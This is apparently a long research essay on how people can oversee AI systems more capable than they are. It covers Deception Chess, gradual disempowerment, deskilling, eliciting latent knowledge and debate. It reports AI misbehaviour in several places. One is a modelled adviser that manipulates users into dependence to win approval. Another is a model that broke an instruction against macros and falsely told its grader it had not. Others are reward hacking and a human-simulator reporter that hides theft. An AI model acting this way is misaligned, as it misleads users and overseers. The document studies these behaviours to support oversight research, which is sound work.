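In 2023, Zane, a user of the online forum LessWrong, organised games of "Deception Chess", based on a suggestion by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. A weak player faces a stronger opponent and gets advice from three experts, each good enough to beat that opponent. One expert is honest and the other two want her to lose, but she does not know which one is honest. People are in a similar position when they rely on AI systems that understand a problem better than they do and some of those systems may be working against them.

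She can ask the experts for their reasons and let them criticise one another. But a typical position allows about thirty moves, so the next three moves by each side can go in roughly 700 million ways. A dishonest expert needs only one bad move whose consequences lie further ahead than she can see, and can usually say something true in its favour, such as that it attacks the enemy king. If the honest expert points out the danger, the other two can say that she has an easy defence. Following the majority would make things worse, because two of the three experts are lying. Volunteers have played too few of these games to show how often the liars would succeed.

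A chess player who takes advice and loses will notice the loss, but she may not know which of her forty moves was the mistake or who recommended it. She can use a computer to find the mistake afterwards. A company that follows an AI system's plan for five years and then goes bankrupt can't replay those years with a different plan, and no program can calculate what would have happened.

People can still learn to recognize strategies they currently miss. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a chess program that became far stronger than any person by playing against itself. They searched the program's internal activity for patterns that distinguished its chosen lines of play from worse ones. They kept only the patterns that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples and that did not already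 appear in human play. For each remaining pattern, they selected positions in which it affected the best move.

Four of the world's top grandmasters tried some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's moves in others, and then tried new ones based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's move more often after studying its play. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The researchers had also filtered out the concepts hardest to teach. Still, the study is good evidence that human experts can learn some of the concepts a superhuman system uses.

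This result is less encouraging for everyone else. The pupils were among the best players alive, and they were learning from a program that was not designed to mislead them. They could also assume that AlphaZero's moves were good, because it had beaten Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. A patient or small business owner judging an AI system's long-term plan has none of these advantages.

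### An adviser that shapes how much people trust it

So far, a person's willingness to follow advice has been taken as fixed. In practice, it changes as she uses an adviser, and the adviser's own messages can change it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models what happens when this willingness changes. It responds to an old idea in AI safety that a system which can only answer questions is safe because people can ignore it.

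In the model, ε is the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. The rest of the time she does what she would have done anyway. After each round, her reliance changes like this:

New ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how much the latest message encourages her to rely on the adviser, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. A plain, helpful answer has η = 0. A message that flatters her or makes her feel she needs the adviser has a higher η but is slightly less useful, so she approves of it less at the time. Her approval also rises with ε, because someone who already relies on an adviser questions its answers less.

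An adviser that seeks the most approval over the whole relationship can therefore either give the best answer now or give up some approval now to make her more reliant and gain more later. In Oberman's example, a message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 units and, if she does not yet rely on the adviser at all, raises ε from 0 to 0.01. Because reliance does not fade here, the adviser then gains 0.01 units of approval in every later round, with each round counting 5 per cent less than the one before.

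If the relationship lasts fifteen rounds, the extra approval in the fourteen rounds after the first message is worth about 0.097. That is less than the 0.1 the adviser gave up to get it, so the adviser does best by being helpful. With sixteen rounds, the extra approval is worth about 0.102, and building reliance becomes the better policy. If the relationship never ends, the adviser does best by sending 64 reliance-building messages in a row, until the person it advises follows its advice about 47 per cent of the time, and then going back to helpful answers. If each round counts only 1 per cent less than the one before, the adviser keeps sending these messages until she follows about 90 per cent of its advice.

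Each message in this process does little harm, so a safety check that looks at one message at a time will not catch it. Oberman considers two other safeguards. A fixed limit on ε that the adviser cannot change restricts how much control the person can lose from then on. Resetting her reliance often enough removes the adviser's incentive to build it up. Neither safeguard reverses decisions she has already made on bad advice.

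The reset may be hard to carry out. Oberman describes it as a memory wipe, but a company can wipe only the AI system's memory, and the reliance is a habit of the person. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked an AI model for relationship advice every day for five days. One group used a model that remembered nothing from one day to the next. The other groups used models that received either summaries of earlier conversations or personal information from a survey. How competent and useful people found the AI, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them. All the groups talked to an AI system, so the study cannot separate the effect of the conversations from that of answering the same questions every day. But it gives little reason to think that removing an assistant's memory would stop people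 from coming to rely on it.

Oberman's model is deliberately simplified. It assumes that approval rises with reliance, which would need to be measured, and that a person either follows advice or ignores it, though real people also use advice to make their own plans. The example requires an adviser that plans many rounds ahead, so it applies less to a system whose training rewards each answer separately. The model also keeps the person's goals fixed, though advice might change them.

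### What approval can show when judgement has shifted

Approval ratings are useful for detecting problems that users can see. If an assistant becomes rude or gives useless answers, its ratings will fall, and developers should not ignore that. Ratings are more useful when people give them after living with the results, as the regretted messages on Claude.ai suggest. High ratings are weaker evidence than low ones, because the assistant may have changed the standard people use to rate it.

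A biased AI system can shift even simple judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants looked at sets of twelve faces and judged whether each set was more sad or more happy. They then saw the answer of an AI system biased in one direction. They changed their minds about a third of the time when it disagreed with them, and working with it made their own judgements more biased. Someone whose judgement has moved towards an AI system's will agree with it more often, and may conclude that the system has become more accurate.

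Suppose 60 per cent of an AI adviser's users are satisfied in its first year and 80 per cent of the same people in its second. The advice may have improved, or the users may have come to want what the adviser tends to recommend. A developer could find out by showing both years' advice to people who have never used the adviser. If they like both equally, then probably the advice has not improved and the regular users' standards have changed.

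That would still not show whether the change was bad. People who have worked with a good physiotherapist for a year may rightly value painful exercises that a new patient would refuse. The student whose AI tutor taught her to prefer fluent summaries also judges by a new standard, but it has harmed her. Both would rate their teachers highly, so somebody has to examine what they learned to distinguish the two cases, for instance by testing whether the patients can walk further and whether the student can answer an argument she has not seen before.

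## Could people lose influence too slowly for anyone to object?

People could lose influence over the companies, governments and cultures around them through thousands of separate changes, each of which seems reasonable and injures nobody in particular. Someone who regrets sending a message that a chatbot wrote can point to the message, but people who lose influence gradually may have no single change to object to. Some of the loss would be easy to see, and people already protest about AI and jobs, but it is harder to see whether their protests are becoming less effective.

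### Why institutions serve people

The best-known account of such a loss is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). In its account, people could lose influence even if every AI system did what its owner asked, none tried to seize power, and AI did not suddenly become much more capable.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
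2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because institutions need them. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and an idea dies out unless people pass it on.
3. AI can do more and more of what people now do. Firms and governments that insist on human staff fall behind those that do not.
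4. As institutions come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike achieves little if the employer can manage without the strikers.
5. A loss of influence over one institution spreads to others. Companies that profit from AI can spend more on lobbying, and looser rules then let them profit more.
6. People may end up unable to command resources or affect what happens to them, perhaps permanently.

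Kulveit and colleagues think that the unintended influence in the second step matters more than deliberate influence, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Historians have linked the growth of public education and political rights to governments' need for skilled workers and willing soldiers.

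The fifth step responds to the hope that institutions will keep one another in check. If people lose their wages to AI, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this would help people financially, but point out that it makes people depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them.

Sharma and colleagues suggest how the distortions they found in individual conversations could contribute to a gradual loss of human influence. Teams of people and AI systems may outcompete people working alone, and if the teams' work reflects people's values less well, so will a growing share of important work.

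The fourth step is the easiest to doubt. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. So a group can keep its influence after employers stop needing it, at least while most other people still work.

### A state that needs its taxpayers less

Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear to "rentier states", whose governments rely largely on income such as oil revenue. Because these governments tax their citizens little, citizens participate less in politics, and the governments can use their wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal.

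AI could have a similar effect. In a hypothetical country, the government at first raises 100 billion a year, mostly from taxes on people's wages and spending. Fifteen years later, AI does most of the work, and the government raises 200 billion a year, mostly from AI companies.

| | At first | Fifteen years later |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on people's wages and spending | 80 billion | 40 billion |
| Taxes on AI companies | 20 billion | 160 billion |
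| Revenue lost if people pay no tax for a month | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Revenue lost if AI companies move a quarter of their business abroad | 5% | 20% |

The government also runs technical colleges, which cost 5 billion a year. At first their graduates' higher earnings bring in an extra 6 billion in tax, more than the colleges cost. Fifteen years later few employers want the graduates, and the extra tax has fallen to 2 billion. The finance ministry closes the colleges and gives young people a generous allowance instead.

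By then nearly everyone has a higher income, and elections take place as before. But when voters ask for a limit on the electricity that data centres use, the companies threaten to move. The minister has to weigh the voters' anger against losing a fifth of the budget.

Norway has earned a great deal from oil since the 1970s and is still a secure democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before the oil arrived. So a government that could manage without its citizens' taxes will not necessarily ignore them. But while oil can replace tax revenue, Norway's government still needs people to staff its police and courts, and they can refuse orders. AI could replace some of these people as well as tax revenue.

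### What would a complaint say?

Someone making a complaint usually names a decision, who made it, and someone it harmed. A citizen of the invented country who felt that people like her no longer mattered would have trouble naming any of these.

The decision to close the colleges was sensible on the ministry's figures. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that people can have good reasons each time they hand a decision to an automated system, while the combined effect weakens the institutions they use to challenge decisions. Citizens came to matter less through the choices of many employers, customers and foreign competitors, without anyone deciding on that outcome. Even if a court ordered the ministry to reopen the colleges, it could not make employers need the graduates.

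A student who lost her place can complain about that injury. A gradual loss of influence may be harder to object to, because it affects every citizen a little each year while most of them are getting richer. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment" and warn that economic growth may hide it. As in Parfit's case of the Harmless Torturers, no single act makes a noticeable difference, but here the victims may feel better every year.

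### People notice, vote and organise

Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as a process in which each loss of influence leads to further losses. Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such accounts leave out how society would react. In Jedlička's view, disruptive technologies have also provoked resistance, which can slow or redirect a change.

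One of Jedlička's reasons is that people act on what they believe is happening. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, whether AI caused a round of layoffs may matter less than whether the public blames AI for it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of very advanced AI changes society enough to redirect the development or governance of AI. If this is right, people who believe a warning can object to a harm before they suffer it. This seriously challenges the idea that an unnoticed loss of influence will meet no opposition.

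People also organise. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were. Countries will also react differently. The European Union's tradition of workers' rights and social security might soften job losses, while China's government has tighter control over how companies use AI. A uniform worldwide loss of influence therefore seems unlikely.

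Some of the conflict is already visible. Jedlička cites surveys from 2025 and 2026 in which the public is divided over how AI affects jobs, how far to trust it and how to govern it. Opponents have gone on hunger strike and tried to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data, and unions have bargained over the use of AI. Jedlička thinks these protests are too small to stop the spread of AI but could grow quickly if their causes remain. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, says that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

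This resistance is good evidence against any version of the argument in which nobody notices anything, but weaker evidence that people will keep their influence. The Luddites noticed, organised and lost, and Jedlička accepts that such revolts often had only a short-lived effect. The Hollywood writers had more leverage because the studios still needed scripts. Much therefore depends on timing. The prediction may fail if enough people take it seriously and resist while institutions still need them, but people who wait until AI has replaced them may be just as angry and have much less power.

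Kulveit and colleagues suggest that resistance might also fail because a government with AI surveillance may be able to predict unrest and stop it early, and because a country that limits AI on its own may lose ground to others. Jedlička concedes that people could lose influence gradually for a long time before any revolt, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order.

People may also object to the harm they can see and win a remedy that makes their loss of influence worse. For example, workers who have lost their jobs might campaign for a state income and get it. This would address their lost wages but leave them dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

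### Which signs would come early?

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. This requires sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting on the decision. Sensing can fail if the available measures change only after the situation has. Wages may be such a measure. In a simple model of automation that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and collapse only later, before AI has taken over every task. For years, rising pay would give people reason to think nothing was wrong.

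Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures that include AI's share of GDP, the share of major company decisions made mostly by AI systems, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how complicated laws have become. Most of these measure how much work AI does, not how much influence people have lost. AI might do more work without reducing people's influence if, for example, it helped officials write clearer laws that are closer to what voters want. Kulveit and colleagues say that distinguishing helpful uses of AI from harmful displacement is an unsolved research problem.

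Other signs are closer to influence itself, but each has an innocent explanation as well.

| Possible early sign | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People pay a smaller share of all taxes | The government can afford to ignore them | A reform moved taxes from workers to companies |
| Officials overrule AI recommendations less often | They no longer judge for themselves | The recommendations have improved |
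| Policy follows public opinion less often | Votes and protests carry less weight | A budget crisis ruled out popular policies |
| An office struggles to work with its AI systems switched off | People could not take the work back | The workload has grown |

No single sign would prove that people are losing influence, but several changing together over many years would be hard to dismiss. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests this kind of long-term study for military AI, because human control might shrink in small ways that nobody detects until people have given up their authority.

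Someone would also have to decide whose influence to count. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents human influence as a number between 0 and 1, and acknowledges that the number doesn't show how that influence is divided among people. The number could stay the same while a few executives gained influence and everyone else lost it.

An institution can test for the last sign in the table by switching its AI systems off for a day. The result will depend on whether the staff still know how to do the work.

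### How checking skills might fade

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that using AI for long periods wears down the skills people need to supervise it. They draw on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that automation takes away the everyday practice operators need to step in when it fails.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) applies a similar idea to contestation. Appeals and audits need trained people with time and authority, and a government that delegates more each year may stop maintaining them. In the paper's simulation, human capacity is irreversibly lost after 15–20 years. Adding ways to contest decisions and rules that reserve attention for high-impact problems delays the loss to 25–35 years but does not prevent it. These periods depend on the simulation's assumptions,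 so they are not a forecast for any real government.

The most discussed real evidence is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool to mark suspected growths on the screen. It compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after, when the tool was on for some days and off for others. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

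At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. A patient whose adenoma the doctor misses goes home reassured and knows of no reason to complain. The doctor does not know about the mistake either.

The study cannot prove that the doctors lost skill, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used the tool. Something else could have changed between the autumn and the winter. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) points out that the study does not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and does not make clear whether the later patients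 examined without AI were chosen at random.

Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may simply have looked less carefully on days without it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a trial in Norway, offers some support for this. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before they used AI and in 27.2 per cent after they stopped. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant.

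Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any decline may disappear once doctors stop using the tool. Their trial could have missed a small lasting decline, partly because some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the final phase. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed research on AI in diagnosis and concluded that the research does not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

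A temporary decline would still matter, because most hospitals that adopt such a tool will presumably keep it. If doctors get used to the tool and pay less attention without it, they will be least careful when it breaks down.

### When a better checker leaves weaker staff

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models how an organisation could lose its ability to catch errors even if its managers make sensible choices. The figures that follow are illustrative and use assumed values, not data from a real organisation.

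In the model, staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. They have three sources of evidence, which add up: what people without special training would notice, worth 0.25 units, the staff's own skill K, and the checker's contribution G. If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5 per cent of good work, then

Share of errors detected = Φ(√(0.25 + K + G) − 1.645)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. More evidence makes it easier to tell errors from good work, so staff detect more of them. If the checker fails, G drops to zero.

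Skill fades unless the staff practise or train, and both cost money. The organisation pays for the amount of skill that minimises the combined cost of training, practice and undetected errors. With a weak checker (G = 2.25), raising skill (K) from 2 to 3 increases detection from 68 to 76 per cent, which may well be worth the expense. With a strong checker (G = 16), the same improvement increases detection only from 99.6 to 99.7 per cent, so the organisation pays for much less skill. The table shows the model's results when the checker fails after working for a long time.

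| Simulated result | Weak checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|
| Skill the staff still have (K) | 5.12 | 0.48 |
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors detected ten periods later | 77.8% | 71.5% |

The managers in this model foresee the loss of skill, and the organisation bears the full consequences of every error. Over a long history that includes failures, the organisation misses 8.8 per cent of errors with the strong checker and 15 per cent with the weak one, so the strong checker is the better choice overall. The danger is concentrated just after a failure, when the staff miss almost four errors in five.

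The recovery in the last row assumes that everyone knows the checker has failed and that retraining starts at once. A checker can also fail without anyone realising, for instance when the work changes and it does not detect the new kinds of error. Nobody would start retraining, and staff who had relied on an excellent checker would be poorly placed to notice the failure. Gan and Gan recommend regularly testing both the checker and the unaided staff on new cases whose answers are known.

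The model assumes that a better checker makes human skill less valuable, but some tools may make it more valuable by giving experts more to interpret. Gan and Gan also acknowledge that no study has yet shown the whole chain from less practice to weaker detection to recovery time.

An organisation could protect itself by setting a minimum level of skill for its staff. In the illustration, requiring them to catch half of all errors without the strong checker adds about 15 per cent to the organisation's costs. Accepting more false alarms during a failure also helps. Tolerating them on 20 per cent of good work instead of 5 per cent raises detection at the start of the failure from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent.

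Some industries already require workers to keep practising. To keep an active licence, an American nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. But these rules preserve only the skills they cover. In 2016 a government auditor found that the American aviation regulator was not in a good position to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand.

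A welfare agency could apply the same idea to appeals. Reviewers who always see the model's answer first may gradually forget how to assess an illness that comes and goes. If each reviewer had to decide some cases every month before seeing the model's answer, they would stay in practice, and the agency would find out how often they disagree with the model.

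## Can AI systems reveal harms that people cannot see?

The woman whose AI-drafted will left out part of her estate could have asked the system whether anything was missing and relied on it to disclose the information it had. She could also have relied on a different AI system to act as her advocate, finding mistakes and objecting to them for her.

Either kind of help could make up for some of the complaints that people don't make because they can't see the harm. AI systems already catch some errors that people overlook, such as the mistake about meiosis that twelve teaching experts accepted. But in several experiments AI help made people no better at spotting an AI system's mistakes, and in one, people who had AI help corrected fewer of them.

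### The diamond in the vault

It is hard to get an AI system to report what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the report that gave this problem its name, describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras, locks and other machinery. The system predicts what the cameras will show after a given series of actions, and it carries out the series whose predicted footage looks best to the owners. Its plans are too complicated for the owners to follow. Some plans stop thieves, while others let the diamond be stolen but produce equally good footage by putting a fake in its place or tampering with the camera.

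To predict the footage well, the system may have to track what happens to the diamond itself. Its internal activity may then contain information about whether the diamond is safe, even if nothing it displays reveals this. The owners therefore add a reporter, a part that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", and train it by rewarding answers that match their own.

An honest reporter would answer from what the system has worked out about the diamond, while a human simulator would answer with what it predicts a person watching the footage would believe.

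| What happened | Owners' answer | Honest reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief took it after tampering with the camera | Yes | No | Yes |

Both reporters give the owners' answer when the footage is accurate, so training on those cases favours neither. If someone has tampered with the camera, the owners' answer is wrong, and training penalises the honest reporter for giving the correct one.

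Training rewards a reporter for giving the answer people believe, whether or not it is true. A human simulator, which predicts what people believe, therefore gets a perfect score on any set of cases, while an honest reporter gets one only if people were right about every case in the set. If the system's owners leave out every case they might have misjudged, the honest reporter can at best tie with the simulator. Which reporter they get then depends on something other than their judgements, such as which is easier for the system to learn.

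Extra cameras expose some thefts, but a human simulator can learn to predict what people would conclude from all the cameras together. Giving the owners more time or better advice has the same limit. If some cases still look identical to the owners, as in Mahran's lemma, nobody can use their answers to tell the two reporters apart.

The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and co-authors wrote the report, ran a contest for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* describes one strategy, among the honourable mentions, that uses pairs of cases with identical footage, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. A human simulator has to answer the same way in both, so trainers could reward reporters whose answers differ between the two. But a reporter might only vary its wording according to which plan the system had chosen, and still say that the diamond was safe.

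An AI system can fail to reveal a harm even when no one intends to deceive. Suppose an AI adviser has worked out from medical data that a painkiller is riskier than most doctors think. If its developer trains it on doctors' ratings, it may learn to tell patients that the drug is as safe as doctors believe.

An AI system also needs information about a harm to disclose it. The welfare agency's benefits model had learned only to predict caseworkers' refusals, so even full disclosure would reveal only its prediction that a caseworker would refuse.

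### Training a model to confess

Developers have tried to reward honesty separately from good work. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answer with a report on whether it had kept to its instructions. The reward for this confession depended only on its honesty, and admitting a fault did not lower the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases.

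This result is encouraging for misconduct that the model has recognised. But a judge still has to decide whether a confession is honest, and the method works only if telling the truth is the easiest way to satisfy that judge. This is plausible when a model has plainly broken a rule, since a cover story would have to fit the evidence. It is less plausible when the judge could not have found the fault itself. Confessions also won't reveal a wrong answer that the model has not recognised as wrong.

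### Translating internal activity into text

Another approach is to read a language model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers called activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Anthropic's Claude models to translate activations into English.

1. The researchers take an activation from the model they want to study.
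2. One copy of the model turns the activation into a short text.
3. Another copy sees only the text and tries to recreate the activation.
4. Training rewards both copies when the recreated activation is close to the original.

If the text omits something important, the second copy has less information to use, so training tends to make the text more informative. No person rates the descriptions, so the main training does not reward telling people what they already believe. It also doesn't require the text to be true or readable. The researchers kept it readable by first training both copies on ordinary summaries. After that step, the texts accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of the variation between activations, rising to 60 to 80 per cent by the end of training.

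The method exposed a case in which Claude Mythos Preview broke an instruction and concealed it. The instructions for a training task prohibited macros, which are shortcuts that generate code. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The translated activations described this line as a way to mislead the grader, but the model's written output contained no such reasoning.

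Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether a translation described something that affected the model's behaviour. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, under instructions in which even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translated text, converted the original and edited texts back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. After this change, the model gave odd numbers much more often.

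A harder test used a model that researchers had given a hidden motive, which led to odd habits such as putting chocolate in every recipe. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), AI auditors using the translations failed to identify the motive in most attempts, but they succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent, compared with under 3 per cent for auditors using other tools.

The translations sometimes contain fabricated details. For example, one attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. A reader can check such a detail against the text, but cannot check a claim about the model's reasoning this way. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims were more reliable when they recurred in the translations of neighbouring words. The method would also be impractical to run on everything a popular model does, because it produces hundreds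 of words or word fragments for every activation it translates.

Probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, take little compute to run. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that models show a clear internal signal when they cheat to earn credit for a task, and that probes can detect it in real time. But probes usually learn from labelled examples, so they work best on kinds of cheating that people have already recognised.

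Developers need tools for monitoring models' internal activity more as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully explaining how neural networks work, but now prioritises research that could improve safety within about 18 months. Lindsey warns that methods for monitoring internal activity are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

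Even a reliable translation would reach the developer first. The developer could then correct an error that nobody had complained about, but the people affected could contest the error only if somebody told them about it and they could understand why it was bad.

### One AI system objects to another's work

An advocate can examine the first system's work and point out a mistake without access to that system's internal activity. Suppose the AI system that drafted a woman's will claims, "This will leaves everything you own to your partner." She gives the will to a second AI system and asks it to find an error.

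1. The advocate makes a specific objection, that the will does not cover property she acquires later.
2. It gives evidence she can check. The will makes two gifts, the house and the savings, and has no clause about anything else.
3. She asks herself which clause would cover a piece of land bought next year. She rereads the page and finds none.
4. The first system replies that the law would give the land to her partner anyway.
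5. The advocate answers that where she lives, an unmarried partner inherits nothing automatically, and shows her the official guidance. She reads it and has the will corrected before signing.

A critique becomes a debate when the criticized system defends its work. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way of supervising AI in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and each is rewarded for convincing a human judge. They disagree about a large claim, then about one part of it, and keep narrowing the dispute until the judge can settle it. The hope is that a false claim will be harder to defend than a true one, because an able opponent can keep attacking its weak point.

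In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) define a "witness" as evidence that proves an error and that someone can check by looking at a small part of the answer. A failed test of a computer program is one example. Critics get a limited chance to produce a witness, and an answer counts as "critique-resilient" if none of their witnesses holds up.

A witness that holds up guarantees that the answer is wrong, but the lack of one doesn't show that the answer is right, because other critics, a different checker or more time might have produced one. Marro and colleagues also accept that such witnesses are rare in some subjects. For example, no single sentence in the student's essays could prove that her tutor had taught her a poor standard.

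### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Critique and debate can fail even when an advocate correctly suspects that a claim is false. Beth Barnes described such a failure in 2020, after studying debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater can build a long argument in which every step looks plausible but one is wrong, and no one, including the debater, knows which. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

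Suppose an AI system advises a pension fund that it can safely raise its payments, and supports this with 100 linked estimates. A second AI system disputes the conclusion, but could find the bad estimate only by redoing years of work. The trustees will accept the argument if their rule is to accept any argument in which nobody has shown them a flaw. But if they reject every argument they cannot check completely, they will also reject long arguments that are sound. Either way, the trustees learn little from the debate about which system is right.

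*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the rules to remove the dishonest debater's advantage. One AI system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. Another, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true. The prover must then choose one of the smaller claims and say whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this process on the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

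The estimator does not have to find the flaw. In the pension example, it could give each estimate a 99 per cent chance of being right. A prover that cannot identify the wrong estimate cannot reliably pick one whose probability is too low. On average, 100 such estimates would contain one error, which makes them a poor basis for raising pensions.

The proof that an honest system can win this game relies on several assumptions:

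- The honest argument must be stable, so that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims hardly affect the conclusion. A chain of 100 independent steps that must all hold is unstable, because lowering each step from 100 to 99 per cent lowers the chance that the whole chain holds to 37 per cent. A conclusion that needs any 60 of 100 separate surveys to be sound is much more stable.
- The estimator must have roughly as much computing power as the prover.
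- People must judge the smallest claims correctly.
- Training must actually lead both systems to play well.

The protocol therefore protects people against some obfuscated arguments, but it also rejects true claims supported only by fragile arguments. It requires people to judge the smallest claims correctly, so it does not cover work in which every part, however small, depends on a disputed standard.

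### What happened when people had help

Debate has helped people answer questions correctly in some experiments. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues asked human judges to answer questions about stories they could not read in full. Judges who heard two human experts argue for opposite answers chose correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for those who heard one expert. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used AI debaters and a similar task. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time with debate and 60 per cent without it.

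In Michael and colleagues' comparison, the single expert argued for the wrong answer half the time. Most people, though, consult AI systems that are usually right, so believing the system often works fairly well. An advocate is useful only if people judge more accurately with its help than they would by believing the system. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, knew of no published experiment in which human judges using such a protocol had outperformed judges who consulted a leading AI model that was free to choose its own answer.

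Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, which found that people chatting with an AI model answered hard questions better than either could alone. On the general-knowledge questions, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages to the model, an average of 4.5 rather than 5.6. Recchia and colleagues think that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusted the model. The pattern doesn't prove this, since people may also talk longer about harder questions. The explanation also doesn't fit the study's other task, which asked about long stories that nobody had time to read. The number of messages made no difference in that task.

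If the explanation is right, the gain came from knowledge that people had and the model lacked, and it will shrink as models improve. Suppose a model answers 70 per cent of questions correctly, and a person knows the answers to a fifth of the questions it gets wrong. Together they can reach 76 per cent. If a better model answers 98 per cent correctly, they can reach 98.4 per cent if the person still knows a fifth of the rest, but she adds nothing if she knows none of them.

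In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer and a warning that it was usually but not always correct, then did about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them also received questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

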